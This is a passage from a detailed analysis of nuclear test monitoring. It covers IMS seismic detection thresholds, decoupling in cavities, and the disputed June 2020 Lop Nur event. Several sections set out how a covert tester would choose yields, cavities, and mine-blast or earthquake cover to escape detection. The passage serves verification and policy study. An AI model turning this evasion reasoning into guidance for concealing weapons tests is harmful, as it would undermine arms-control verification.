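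The factor of 70 also holds only at low frequencies, but much of the sensitivity of regional stations comes from high frequencies. If the effective factor at a regional station were 30, magnitude 2.8 would correspond to about 0.7 kt instead of 1.6 kt. The calculation for regional networks therefore probably overstates the yield that could go undetected in a salt cavity.

### Why the official figure is 500 tons

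In a statement on 30 October 2025, Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, had made the much stronger claim that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". That cannot be literally true, because a hydronuclear test produces so little to detect. The statement of February 2026 instead gave a limit of 500 tonnes, and in August APLN (2026), a policy network for the Asia-Pacific region, published a text by Floyd that repeated the figure.

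The February statement refers to detecting explosions, but does not mention identifying them. It also doesn't specify a probability, a region or whether the explosion is coupled. In April, Floyd told reporters at the United Nations that the network would detect any nuclear explosion of 500 tonnes or more, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation. This suggests that the figure applies worldwide. Below that yield, Floyd said, the organisation was "way less confident". The figure is best understood as the yield above which the CTBTO is willing to promise detection anywhere. Smaller explosions may still be detected, depending on where they happen.

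This fits the National Research Council's worldwide estimate surprisingly well. A threshold of magnitude 3.8 corresponds to 220 tons where the rock transmits waves well and 560 tons where it transmits them poorly. An organisation that wants one number for the whole world has to use something close to the second. The lower figures all apply to favourable places or larger sets of stations:

- about 90 tons for IMS primary stations in the parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa with good transmission;
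- about 20 tons where regional networks add to the coverage;
- about 5 tons at closely watched test sites.

The figures of 500 tons and 20 tons therefore don't contradict each other. But Floyd did not explain where the 500-ton figure came from, so its closeness to 560 tons could be a coincidence.

Another possible source is the network's everyday performance. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events that the CTBTO's data centre listed between 2003 and 2025 in a large area around Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. Small earthquakes should become steadily more numerous as the magnitude falls, but in the official bulletin they do so only down to about magnitude 4.0. Below that, the bulletin still lists many events but misses an increasing share. In that region, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to a coupled explosion of about 350 tons.

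That is noticeably worse than the modelled threshold of 3.4 for Asia. Part of the reason may be that after an event registers at three stations, software still has to associate the signals correctly and analysts have to review the event before it reaches the bulletin. Kitov's value is also an approximate reading from a graph. Still, it measures what the system delivered over two decades, and it gives some reason to take the official caution seriously.

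The need to identify explosions as well as detect them could also have influenced the figure. With distant stations, identification requires a signal half a magnitude unit larger than detection does. Adding this to a worldwide detection threshold of 3.8 gives 4.3, or about 700 tons in good regions and 1.8 kt in poor ones. A promise to identify explosions everywhere from distant signals alone would therefore require a limit above 500 tons.

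Stations also break down. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that the certified primary seismic stations delivered 87.8 percent of their data in 2024, and the auxiliary ones 84.1 percent. Missing data can raise the threshold in a given region on a given day above the published one.

None of this converts usefully into a decoupled yield. Multiplying 500 tons by 70 gives 35 kt, which would need an impossibly large cavity. A fully decoupled 1 kt explosion has an apparent yield of tens of tons, so monitors could detect it only with regional stations and methods that the official figure does not reflect.

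### What lowered the thresholds

When analysts add the aligned recordings from an array of *n* sensors, the signal becomes *n* times larger but random noise grows only by a factor of √*n*, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by √*n*. With 16 sensors, the ratio improves fourfold, or by 0.6 magnitude units. By the relation for small explosions, the array can then detect a test with a quarter of the yield that a single sensor could detect. Kitov points out that real arrays gain somewhat less, partly because the signals never line up perfectly.

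Arrays could already detect small explosions at long range in the 1980s. On 11 July 1985 the NORESS array in Norway recorded a 0.25 kt explosion at Semipalatinsk, 3,800 km away. The signal was about 30 times stronger than the noise, so the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the array could detect much smaller explosions at that distance. Filtering also helped reveal small tests. In a Norwegian recording from 1984, waves from a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union hid a test of about 0.5 kt that followed roughly a minute later. The test stood out clearly when analysts kept only the higher frequencies.

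Arrays and filters still depend on a signal rising above the noise. The standard detector at the CTBTO's data centre compares the recording's average strength over the last few moments with its average over a longer period, and declares a signal when the ratio passes a set value. Waveform matching uses the signal's shape, which the standard detector ignores. Two events in nearly the same place send waves along nearly the same path, so their recordings at a station look alike, even if one event is far smaller. A computer can slide the recording of a known event along new data to search for a faint copy.

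Kitov writes that matching new recordings against a template from an earlier event can reveal a signal with about a tenth of the amplitude of computer-generated random noise, and that the method lowers the detection threshold by a factor of ten. Finding a signal in real noise is harder, because real noise contains waves from other small events that may resemble the template. The earlier event also has to be close to the new one, within several kilometres for regional stations and tens of kilometres for distant ones. The estimate Liang cites, a few tons or less, therefore applies to known test sites.

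In a recent trial, Kitov used 76 earlier events as templates to search three days of IMS data from June 2020 for the area around Lop Nur. The search found 30 possible events, while the official bulletin listed one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, and most were in places with known activity, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has checked them, so some may be false. In earlier trials, where experienced analysts reviewed the results, template matching added 50 to 70 percent to the official list. The CTBTO's regular bulletin does not include events found this way, so its detection threshold depends on the organization's procedures as well as its instruments. A lower threshold would give analysts many more harmless events to explain.

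The auxiliary stations also record continuously, but the treaty's scheme uses their data only to refine the analysis of events that the primary stations have already detected. The National Academy of Sciences calculated that searching all the auxiliary data would lower the detection threshold by about 0.25 magnitude units in Europe, Asia and North Africa. In Iran it would fall from about 3.25 to 2.75, enough to detect explosions with roughly a third of the yield. Kitov's search used every available IMS station in this way.

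A station's distance from the test matters more than any of these refinements. The National Research Council found that adding regional recordings to those from distant stations had improved sensitivity by up to a factor of ten in many continental areas. A factor of ten is the difference between its thresholds of magnitude 3.8 for global monitoring and 2.8 for regional monitoring. Many of the regional stations belong to earthquake services and have no formal role in the treaty.

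Regional waves only became this useful after seismologists had calibrated the areas they cross. Waves move at different speeds through different rock, so an event can appear in the wrong place if analysts assume a uniform crust. Analysts correct for this using earlier events whose positions they know. More recently, they have used waves from many earthquakes to build three-dimensional models of the crust, which let them make corrections where there is no known event nearby. In Eurasia, they can use these models to locate small events to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, the limit for an inspection. *Trends in Nuclear Explosion Monitoring Research & Development* (Maceira, Blom and colleagues, 2017) describes the move to three-dimensional models and the move from picking out single arrivals to analysing whole waveforms as two of the field's main trends.

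Over North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, the area of uncertainty in a test's location shrank from 800 to about 100 square kilometres, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. More stations were available for the later tests, and most of those tests were also larger, so better methods do not account for all of the improvement.

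Threshold monitoring, which NORSAR developed, estimates how large an explosion at a site of concern could have been without being noticed. It combines data from several stations, using the time delays expected for waves from that site, and continuously calculates the largest magnitude that could be hidden in the noise. The National Academy of Sciences reported that this limit at Novaya Zemlya was below 2.5 most of the time and close to 2 on quiet days, though earthquakes elsewhere in the region sometimes raised it. On quiet days, this excluded coupled explosions of more than about 10 tons.

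NORSAR's *Site-Specific Threshold Monitoring (SSTM) applied to the Lop Nor test site* (2002) extended the method to China. By August 2025 the CTBTO was running threshold monitoring internally at its data centre in Vienna, and it planned to open the system to outside users after reprocessing its archive.

It is uncertain how much further such methods can lower the thresholds. The National Research Council expected some combination of array processing, waveform matching and extra stations to increase sensitivity up to threefold, well short of the tenfold gain Kitov reports for waveform matching. Even a threefold gain would lower the regional threshold for a coupled explosion from 22 tons to about 7 tons. At a decoupling factor of 70, the threshold for a decoupled explosion would fall from 1.6 kt to about 0.5 kt.

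## The risks an evader runs beyond the seismic threshold

A seismic network with a detection threshold of 90 tons detects nine out of ten explosions of that size, so a test at 89 tons would still have little chance of staying hidden. A government that wants a secret test to almost certainly escape detection would need a yield considerably smaller than the threshold, which marks the explosions that monitors will almost certainly detect.

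### The chance of escape

The National Research Council calculated that the IMS primary stations in Asia, Europe and North Africa have a 90 percent chance of detecting a coupled explosion of 90 tons (magnitude 3.4) in hard rock that transmits seismic waves well. By the same calculation, a tester would have to go down to about 35 tons (magnitude 3.0) to have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection.

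In rock that transmits seismic waves poorly, the two yields are 220 and 90 tons. A 90-ton explosion would therefore escape detection nine times out of ten there, but only once out of ten in rock that transmits the waves well. A tester who misjudged the local rock could easily mistake one case for the other.

The margin is much smaller at a closely watched site. The council put the detection limit at Novaya Zemlya at 5 to 15 tons, so a tester who wants a 90 percent chance of escaping detection would have to keep the apparent yield to about 2 to 5 tons. Even with a cavity in hard rock, the true yield could be at most 200 tons.

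The choice of 90 percent reflects the council's judgement that a tester would accept at most a 10 percent risk of detection when planning, because being caught breaking a major treaty would have serious consequences. Some governments might accept more. The council gave two cases in which a single test could be worth the risk: a nuclear power checking that it had fixed a serious fault in a warhead, and a new nuclear state checking its first implosion bomb, as the United States did with the Trinity test in 1945. A state that tests to show the world it has a bomb, as North Korea did, has no reason to hide the test.

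### Repeated tests

States have usually needed several tests to trust a new weapon. If each test has a 90 percent chance of escaping and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them escape is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each further test:

- one test: 0.9
- two tests: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- three tests: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

To keep a 90 percent chance over three tests, the tester would need about 96.5 percent for each one, and so smaller explosions again.

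The assumption of independence is doubtful. Ground noise changes from day to day, so part of the risk is independent for each test. But tests at one site share the same rock, seismic stations and perhaps cavity. A tester who overestimates the decoupling factor there overestimates it for every test. If the outcome depended entirely on such shared conditions, either all three tests would escape detection or none would, and the chance of all three escaping would stay at 90 percent.

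Other effects make a series of tests riskier than the simple calculation implies. Analysts who detect one test can use its recording as a template to search their archives for fainter ones, so a third test could expose the first two, even years later. Each test also adds staff, equipment and activity at the site. The council's 0.73 is best treated as an illustration because it leaves out both the shared conditions and the added exposure.

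### What the tester cannot know in advance

A tester has to choose a yield before knowing how much the cavity will muffle the seismic signal, and past experiments offer little guidance, especially in hard rock. The National Research Council's seismology subcommittee, which wrote the council's appendix on evasion, thought that a state anxious to avoid detection would assume that a cavity in hard rock reduces the signal by a factor of no more than 10 to 20, and would not test above 500 tons.

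For monitors, caution means assuming that the cavity works well, so the subcommittee gave them a maximum factor of 40. The two kinds of caution lead to very different yields for the same network and the same rock:

- A monitor asks how large an explosion could fall below the 90 percent threshold: 89 tons × 40 = 3.6 kt.
- A tester asks what would probably escape: 35 tons × 10 to 20 = 350 to 700 tons.

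Published limits on evasion can therefore differ by a factor of five to ten without any disagreement about the physics.

An evader also risks a larger yield than planned. A test is most useful when its designers are unsure of the result, but that is also when they are least sure that the cavity is large enough for the yield. Suppose they plan for a yield of 500 tons and a decoupling factor of 20. The seismic signal should then match that of a 25-ton coupled explosion, which the IMS primary stations would probably miss. If the device instead yields 1 kt and overloads the cavity, halving the decoupling factor to 10, the signal matches that of a 100-ton coupled explosion, and the chance of escaping detection drops from more than 90 percent to less than 10 percent.

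### Evidence outside the seismic record

The National Academy of Sciences argued in 2002 that a tester has to evade the whole monitoring system, including intelligence agencies and thousands of instruments unrelated to the treaty. One good clue from any of these sources may be enough to reveal a test, but somebody still has to notice and understand it, and some types of evidence can prove much more than others.

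Leaked radioactive gas would be the most conclusive evidence of a nuclear test. Noble gases such as xenon barely react with rock, so they can travel through cracks to the surface, and certain mixtures of them show that an explosion was nuclear. A decoupled test may be more likely to leak than a coupled one. In a decoupled 1 kt test, the gas would press on about 8,000 square metres of cavity wall at around 150 times atmospheric pressure, and the shock would not melt the surrounding rock as it does in a coupled explosion. Containment methods developed for ordinary tests would therefore help little. Many earlier tests in hard rock at Novaya Zemlya and in eastern Kazakhstan leaked.

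Leith was less confident that gas would reveal a test. He thought a well-contained test of 1 kt or less in hard rock was unlikely to release enough for the IMS to distinguish from the background, which includes gas from nuclear power plants. He also pointed to the French tests in the Pacific, where investigators found no sign that radioactivity had escaped from 121 of 140 explosions. Those were ordinary coupled tests beneath coral rock and seawater, so they are a poor guide to a cavity in granite. Sensors had also improved considerably by 2012. Even so, a failure to detect xenon is weak evidence that no test took place.

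Construction leaves more visible evidence, but it is easier to explain away. Published estimates of cavity size imply that decoupling 1 kt in hard rock requires removing 33,500 to 65,000 cubic metres of rock, or roughly 90,000 to 175,000 tonnes. Dissolving a cavity in salt takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water for every cubic metre of salt, so a cavity for 1 kt would need some 450,000 cubic metres of water, and the resulting brine would need disposal. Finding that much water would be a serious problem in dry parts of Iran, Pakistan or north-western China. But mines produce waste rock every day, and drilling and pumping equipment is common in oil and gas fields, where many salt deposits lie, so satellite images of the work may not reveal its purpose.

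Radar satellites might detect the cavity itself. Analysts can compare radar measurements from successive passes to find places where the ground has risen or sunk by centimetres or less. The subcommittee listed such movement, during construction or after the explosion, as something a tester would have to worry about. It did not estimate how large or how shallow a cavity would have to be for the movement to show, so the added risk is hard to judge.

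Photographs of suspected sites have a better but still mixed record. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about apparent preparations for an underground test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American intelligence, among the best equipped in the world, had missed them. The warning led to action that stopped further work there, so preparations can evidently reveal a test before it happens. At established test sites, activity alone is weak evidence of a banned test, because legal subcritical experiments continue there.

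Intercepted messages and insiders could reveal the purpose of a site as well as its existence. A secret test needs miners, weapons scientists, engineers and officials, and any of them might talk. Neither of the Academies' reports includes an estimate of how often this would happen, and at least one explosion went unreported for years. *The New York Times* reported the 1979 explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Seismologists published an analysis of the old NORSAR recording a year later. A closed state can keep a secret for a long time, and analysts may not recognize an explosion in a recording until they know where and when to look.

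A suspicious event does not always lead to a clear accusation. The Federation of American Scientists recounts a 1999 press report that the CIA could not reach a firm conclusion about the two events at Novaya Zemlya that September. An on-site inspection could look for a shaft, a tunnel or lingering radioactivity, but the treaty must enter into force first. Until then, a government whose test is detected but not identified can deny having tested.

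### Hiding a test among mine blasts

A tester might instead try to pass off the signal as an industrial explosion. Mining companies in the United States set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons every day. Several a month reach a kiloton, and the largest use more than 10 kt of explosive. Judging by total tonnage, these blasts seem to offer plenty of cover for a test.

The seismic signals of mine blasts offer an evader much less cover. Miners fire charges in sequence, each typically below 100 kg, and the largest blasts last tens of seconds. A survey of the former Soviet Union by Khalturin and colleagues, which the National Research Council cites, found that firing in sequence usually makes the signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single charge of the same total size. A nuclear explosion releases its energy almost at once, so it stands out against the small charges around it.

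The subcommittee searched the CTBTO's 2007 and 2008 event bulletins for regions where blasting regularly produced signals above magnitude 3.5. It identified blasting by the concentration of events in daylight, since earthquakes are equally common at night. It found only six such regions, in Wyoming, Mauritania, south-western Russia, northern Kazakhstan, Siberia and eastern Australia, and their largest events had magnitudes of 3.5 to 4.0.

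In 1993, Smith combined recordings of mine blasts with recordings of single explosions and concluded that a nuclear explosion hidden by such a blast could be no more than 10 percent of the total. The subcommittee took a magnitude of 3.9 as equivalent to a coupled nuclear explosion of roughly 200 to 600 tons, which gives a limit of 20 to 60 tons. The limit in the main report is 10 to 50 tons.

Elsewhere the same appendix mentions "a few hundred tons", which is hard to reconcile with its other evidence. Taking 10 percent of the explosive in a blast of several kilotons would give that figure. But if firing in sequence weakens the signal of a 1,000-ton blast by a factor of 30 to 100, the signal matches that of a single charge of only 10 to 33 tons. A coupled nuclear explosion of 100 tons would then produce a stronger signal than the blast meant to hide it. The lower estimates are more convincing,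 except at the few mines where blasts produce unusually strong seismic waves for their size.

Mine blasts are also poor cover for a nuclear test because the biggest ones take place at the surface, while a test has to be deep enough to contain its gas. Blasts in deep mines rarely use more than 10 tons of explosives, because stronger shaking would damage the tunnels. A surface blast makes low-frequency sound in the air (infrasound) that a deep explosion does not, so comparing infrasound with seismic signals can show that part of the energy came from underground. Busy mines also produce many recordings, so analysts know what a normal blast there looks like.

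A mine is more useful as an excuse, because it explains the digging and a government could claim that a suspicious signal came from a single large chemical charge. Reporting chemical explosions of 300 tons or more is voluntary under the treaty, and outsiders cannot easily check the reports. The 2002 committee thought such a claim might make it difficult to win support for an inspection. But hiding a one-kiloton test would still require a decoupling cavity, with all its risks.

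### Hiding a test behind an earthquake

Another old proposal was to wait for a large earthquake and set off the device while the earthquake's waves were still shaking the instruments. Both Academies' reports dismissed this. The tester might have to keep a device ready for years and then decide within minutes that a suitable earthquake had occurred. Analysts could still separate the two signals by frequency and direction, or use stations close to the explosion.

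Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have since found that earthquakes interfere with detection more than this suggests, at least for very small explosions (Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz, *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, 2025). They scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, added them to real data from a seismic array in the same state, and searched the combined data with a waveform-matching detector. The detector found 97 percent of the signals corresponding to a shallow 1.7-ton explosion in ordinary background noise, but 37 percent when the signals overlapped with those of earthquakes.

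The earthquakes in question occurred within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 km away, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). Their closeness helps to explain the difference from the earlier reports. A large, distant earthquake produces mostly low frequencies, which analysts can filter out, but a small one nearby produces many of the same high frequencies as a small explosion. The researchers also tested earthquake swarms and found that overlapping signals cut the detection rate for earthquakes, not explosions, from 92 to 16 percent.

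The experiment contradicts the general claim that earthquakes cannot hide explosions, but it does not show that a state could rely on earthquakes to hide a test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) says the explosion must be so small that only one array can detect it, and no radioactive material may escape. A second array at a different distance would receive the earthquake and explosion waves with different relative timing. The yield in the experiment was also tiny, and a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion would look about eight times larger.

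The result matters to monitors mainly because earthquakes reduce their average sensitivity whether or not an evader times a test to coincide with one. If such interference were present 5 percent of the time, the average detection rate would fall from 97 to 94 percent, and it could fall much further in a region with constant small earthquakes. Carmichael noted that newer instruments have revealed more small earthquakes near North Korea's test site than researchers had realised, so a threshold measured on quiet days may be too optimistic there.

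### The dispute over tests of 1 to 10 kt

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt and possible, at least in principle, for explosions of a few hundred tons in poorly monitored places. They disagree about yields from 1 to 10 kt. The seismology subcommittee called hidden tests of that size, with decoupling factors of 50 to 100, "not credible" for the countries that concern the United States. Leith and Turnbull took them much more seriously. Leith concluded that suitable cavities were feasible up to about 10 kt even in hard rock, and that monitoring networks limited evasion more than engineering did.

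Part of Leith's case now looks weak. He relied on calculations suggesting that explosions of 5 to 15 kt in hard rock might still achieve a decoupling factor of 45 in cavities too small for them. The one nuclear test of an overloaded cavity at such a yield, at Azgir, achieved a factor of only about 12 to 20, even though it was in salt, where decoupling should work better. His main conclusion also implies that evasion becomes harder as networks improve, and regional networks improved greatly in the decade after he wrote.

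He had a stronger point about identification. In July 2000 scientists set off a single 100-ton chemical charge to calibrate seismic stations. It registered at about magnitude 4, and the standard analysis classified it as an earthquake. A nuclear test might therefore be detected but mistaken for an earthquake, particularly in a region where earthquakes are common.

The two sides also assess the obstacles differently. Leith examined cavity construction, stability and containment and judged that a determined state could probably manage each. The National Academy of Sciences accepted that experts could solve many of the individual problems, but asked whether the whole scheme could work. If an evader had a 90 percent chance of overcoming each of seven independent obstacles, it would have less than an even chance of overcoming them all. The obstacles are not really independent, though, because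 a state with long testing experience would be better prepared for most of them. That is one reason the National Research Council considered Russia and China the most capable of evasion.

The full council was more cautious than its subcommittee. It called decoupling "decreasingly credible" above 1 kt but still allowed for evasion up to a few kilotons in some parts of the world. The council's view seems to fit the evidence better. By its figures, the IMS primary stations would probably miss a fully decoupled explosion of 2.5 kt in salt. The subcommittee's stronger claim depends on regional stations, which are sparser in some places than others, and on intelligence whose success rate nobody outside government can check.

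The political debate continues because of that uncertainty. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, argues that covert tests could matter a great deal, and cites a claim that even tests below 500 tons would help designers of modern weapons. If that claim is right, a tester could gain something useful at yields more likely to escape detection, even if a hidden test of several kilotons is implausible.

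## The disputed event at Lop Nur in June 2020

The United States accuses China of setting off a decoupled nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, the site in Xinjiang where China tested weapons until 1996. China denies it. The public evidence is almost entirely a weak seismic signal recorded at one station in Kazakhstan. The waves resembled those of an explosion in one respect, but a signal this small cannot show whether its source was nuclear or whether there was a cavity.

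### The accusation of 6 February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day, DiNanno of the US State Department told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China's army had used decoupling to hide nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He gave no time or magnitude for the alleged test, and no evidence.

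DiNanno also mentioned yields "in the hundreds of tons", but only for tests that China was preparing. Press accounts soon applied the figure to tests that China had allegedly already conducted. Zhou (2026), in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, included the June 2020 test among them. When a reporter later asked about that test's yield, the State Department had no figure to give.

The CTBTO replied on the same day that the IMS had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation on 11 February. According to Liang, it also urged the United States to renew the nuclear powers' commitment to a testing moratorium.

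### Searching without a time

DiNanno had given only a date, so the first outside checks had to cover a whole day or more. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for CSIS, a Washington research institute, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area, where China reportedly used to hold underground tests of less than 10 kt. They found no significant change between the images from 26 March and 25 June 2020.

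They called the result inconclusive because China could have tested elsewhere on the large site or in the tunnels without leaving visible traces. Miners could also have finished excavating a cavity before the first image was taken, and a well-decoupled explosion would disturb the surface less than an ordinary one.

Rodgers and Bermudez also searched geological databases and found no seismic event at the test site that day. They mention only one candidate, a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away at 18:38 local time. Kitov found what appears to be the same event in the CTBTO's official bulletin, listed at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.87. He considered it too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test.

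Kitov did not know whether the date given by the United States was in Chinese, American or universal time, so his waveform-matching search covered 21 to 23 June. The search area measured roughly 780 by 750 km. Of his 30 weak candidates, 12 fell on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June, so the day of the alleged test had no more candidates than the day before. He did not say whether any of them might have been a test.

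His method could easily have missed one. At regional distances it works only within several kilometres of a template, and his 76 templates average one per 7,700 square kilometres. The search also accepted a candidate only if the stations that recorded it had a good enough combined record of detecting events in that area, so a signal that was clear at just one station might not have qualified.

### The details of 17 February

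Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, supplied the missing details eleven days after the accusation. The transcript in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026) gives the time as 09:18 UTC and the magnitude as 2.75. Station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, recorded the event. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, puts the station about 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur.

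Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". He thought the recording did not fit an earthquake or a mine blast.

In a second statement the same day, the CTBTO (2026) said that the IMS had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tons at which the network can identify a test, and the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), PS23 recorded both events.

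Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned these events on 6 February. Its two statements are compatible if read strictly. In the first, it denied that there had been an event with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and in the second, it described events too weak for anyone to establish their characteristics. Analysts can also find a faint signal more easily once they know which minute to check. Even so, the first statement sounded more reassuring than the data justified.

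### One explosion or two events

Yeaw's phrase "singular explosion" is hard to reconcile with two events. He may have meant only that the source was a single charge rather than a mine blast, since he drew that contrast in his next sentence. But he did not mention a second signal, and any explanation of the recording has to account for both signals.

The first signal may have come from an explosion and the second from the collapse of its cavity. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) mentions this explanation but notes that two small earthquakes can produce the same pattern. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), an analysis for the German research institute SWP, treats the collapse as fact. It also describes the signals as two "explosions", a word that neither the CTBTO nor NORSAR used for them.

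One problem with the collapse theory comes from a recording that Yeaw later presented, in which the Americans had lined up the signal of the alleged explosion with the first waves of earthquakes from the region. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes the seismologist Steven Gibbons, who noticed another signal about 10 seconds earlier, from a similar direction. If the later signal was the explosion, the earlier one cannot have been the collapse that followed. The theory would still work if the Americans had lined up the wrong signal. Gibbons had not yet published a conclusion.

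A collapse would also be evidence against effective decoupling, because a cavity that collapsed within seconds was probably too small or too weak for the explosion and so would have muffled the signal less.

The published locations do not fit a collapse either. An explosion and the collapse of its cavity happen in the same place, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart. Both points are more than 100 km from the former test site, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes, although Yeaw placed the explosion "right near" it.

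These distances may mean little because the locations are so uncertain. A single station gives only a rough direction and distance. At 720 km, an error of 5 degrees in direction shifts the estimated location by 63 km, and an error of 8 degrees shifts it by 100 km. NORSAR warned that the data could not tightly constrain the location. The coordinates therefore neither establish nor rule out that the event occurred at the test site.

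### An explosion-like ratio at a single station

NORSAR published its own analysis on 19 February. In the passages that Liang quotes, it reported P-waves that were strong compared with the S-waves, which "can be consistent with explosive sources". It added that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when the observations come from a single good station. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

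The number of stations matters because a slipping fault sends strong P-waves in some directions and strong S-waves in others. Depending on its position, a station may receive an earthquake's P-waves but little of its S-waves. Stations on several sides would show whether the S-waves were weak in every direction or only in some. Rombach writes that national monitoring stations also recorded the event, but he names none. Osugi reports NORSAR's view that only the station in Kazakhstan had detected it.

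Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the wave ratios were consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and was recorded at one station. He thought a natural event was still possible. Both he and Yeaw see features of an explosion, but only Yeaw treats them as nearly decisive.

Seismologists can tell earthquakes from explosions at Lop Nur much better when the signal is strong. On 27 February 2022, an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred close to the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings from across Central Asia and found that the event's signals resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. Waves from a magnitude 4.8 event are about 100 times larger than those from a magnitude 2.75 event, so many more stations can record them. The ten tests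 at the site between 1990 and 1996 were at least as strong, with magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026).

The 2022 event also shows that natural earthquakes occur close to the site, so location alone would not make a small event there suspicious.

### How large an explosion it could have been

If the event was an explosion, its magnitude gives a rough idea of its size. Yeaw did not say which magnitude scale he was using. If 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude, the National Research Council's relation for small coupled explosions gives

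log₁₀(yield in kt) = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70,

or about 20 tons, in rock that transmits seismic waves well. In rock that transmits them poorly, the result is 50 tons. If the figure belongs to another scale and is off by 0.3, the yield changes by a factor of two.

Other published estimates are lower. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, quotes Yeaw as saying the signal matched a nuclear explosion of 10 tons fully coupled in hard rock, or 5 tons of conventional explosive. Osugi reports a NORSAR range of 3 to 15 tons. Much of the difference could come from how magnitude is converted to yield. With the factor of 0.75 that fits larger past tests, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons in good rock. The blog that quoted Gibbons gives the American estimate as 100 tons, which conflicts with Ford and Rombach and is probably a mistake.

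To allow for decoupling, the table multiplies each estimate by 20 and 40, the range from chemical explosions in hard rock.

| Basis of the estimate | If coupled | Decoupled by 20 | Decoupled by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORSAR, low end | 3 tons | 60 tons | 120 tons |
| State Department | 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons |
| NORSAR, high end | 15 tons | 300 tons | 600 tons |
| National Research Council relation, good transmission | 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons |
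| National Research Council relation, poor transmission | 50 tons | 1 kt | 2 kt |

The same signal could therefore correspond to a yield anywhere from 3 tons to 2 kt. Yeaw was right to say at the Hudson Institute that the yield was "impossible to tell" from the magnitude. Lop Nur is probably in one of the regions that transmit seismic waves better, so the last row is the least likely.

A decoupling factor of 70 would raise the State Department's figure of 10 tons to 700 tons, but that factor comes from an explosion in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is "built into a salt lake". Lop Nur is also the name of a dry salt lake, but *Geology of the Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor* (1994) describes the rock in which China tested as dense granite and metamorphosed sediment.

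The hard-rock decoupling factors are uncertain, though the Nevada experiment of September 2026 may eventually narrow the range. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked that experiment to the accusation against China. The geology of the test site is relevant only if the event happened there.

Rombach uses the decoupled yield as evidence that the explosion was nuclear. He multiplies 10 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 and argues that the result, 200 to 400 tons, is more than the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments release. This argument is circular because the yield is that high only if there was a cavity, and nothing in the seismic data shows that there was one. Without a cavity, about 5 tons of chemical explosive would explain the signal. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026),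 from the Polish research institute PISM, lists a large conventional blast and a misread subcritical experiment among the possible errors.

### What rests on undisclosed intelligence

American officials cannot have learned the most serious parts of their accusation from the seismic recording, namely that China's army used decoupling, why it did so, and what yields it had planned for future tests. Ford argues that the officials must be drawing on secret intelligence, and he finds their claims highly credible. He has inside knowledge of the subject, having supervised both DiNanno and Yeaw in government, but he has also long favoured small American nuclear tests, which the accusation would help to justify.

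Some information about activity at Lop Nur was public before the alleged test. According to Ford, the State Department's compliance report of June 2020 described extensive excavation at the site and the use of explosive containment chambers. It also said that China had frequently blocked data from its IMS stations, and referred to further information in a classified annex. Officials had drafted the report before 22 June, so it can support suspicion about the site but can't establish whether a test took place that day.

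Later reports added little that outsiders can check. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, a former senior official said that information about the test had been declassified. RBC-Ukraine's *Nuclear weapons of new generation* (2026) summarises another CNN report, in which unnamed people familiar with intelligence assessments said again that China had conducted a secret test at Lop Nur in June 2020. At the Hudson Institute, a Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion rested more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence. Yeaw referred him back to the time, station and magnitude.

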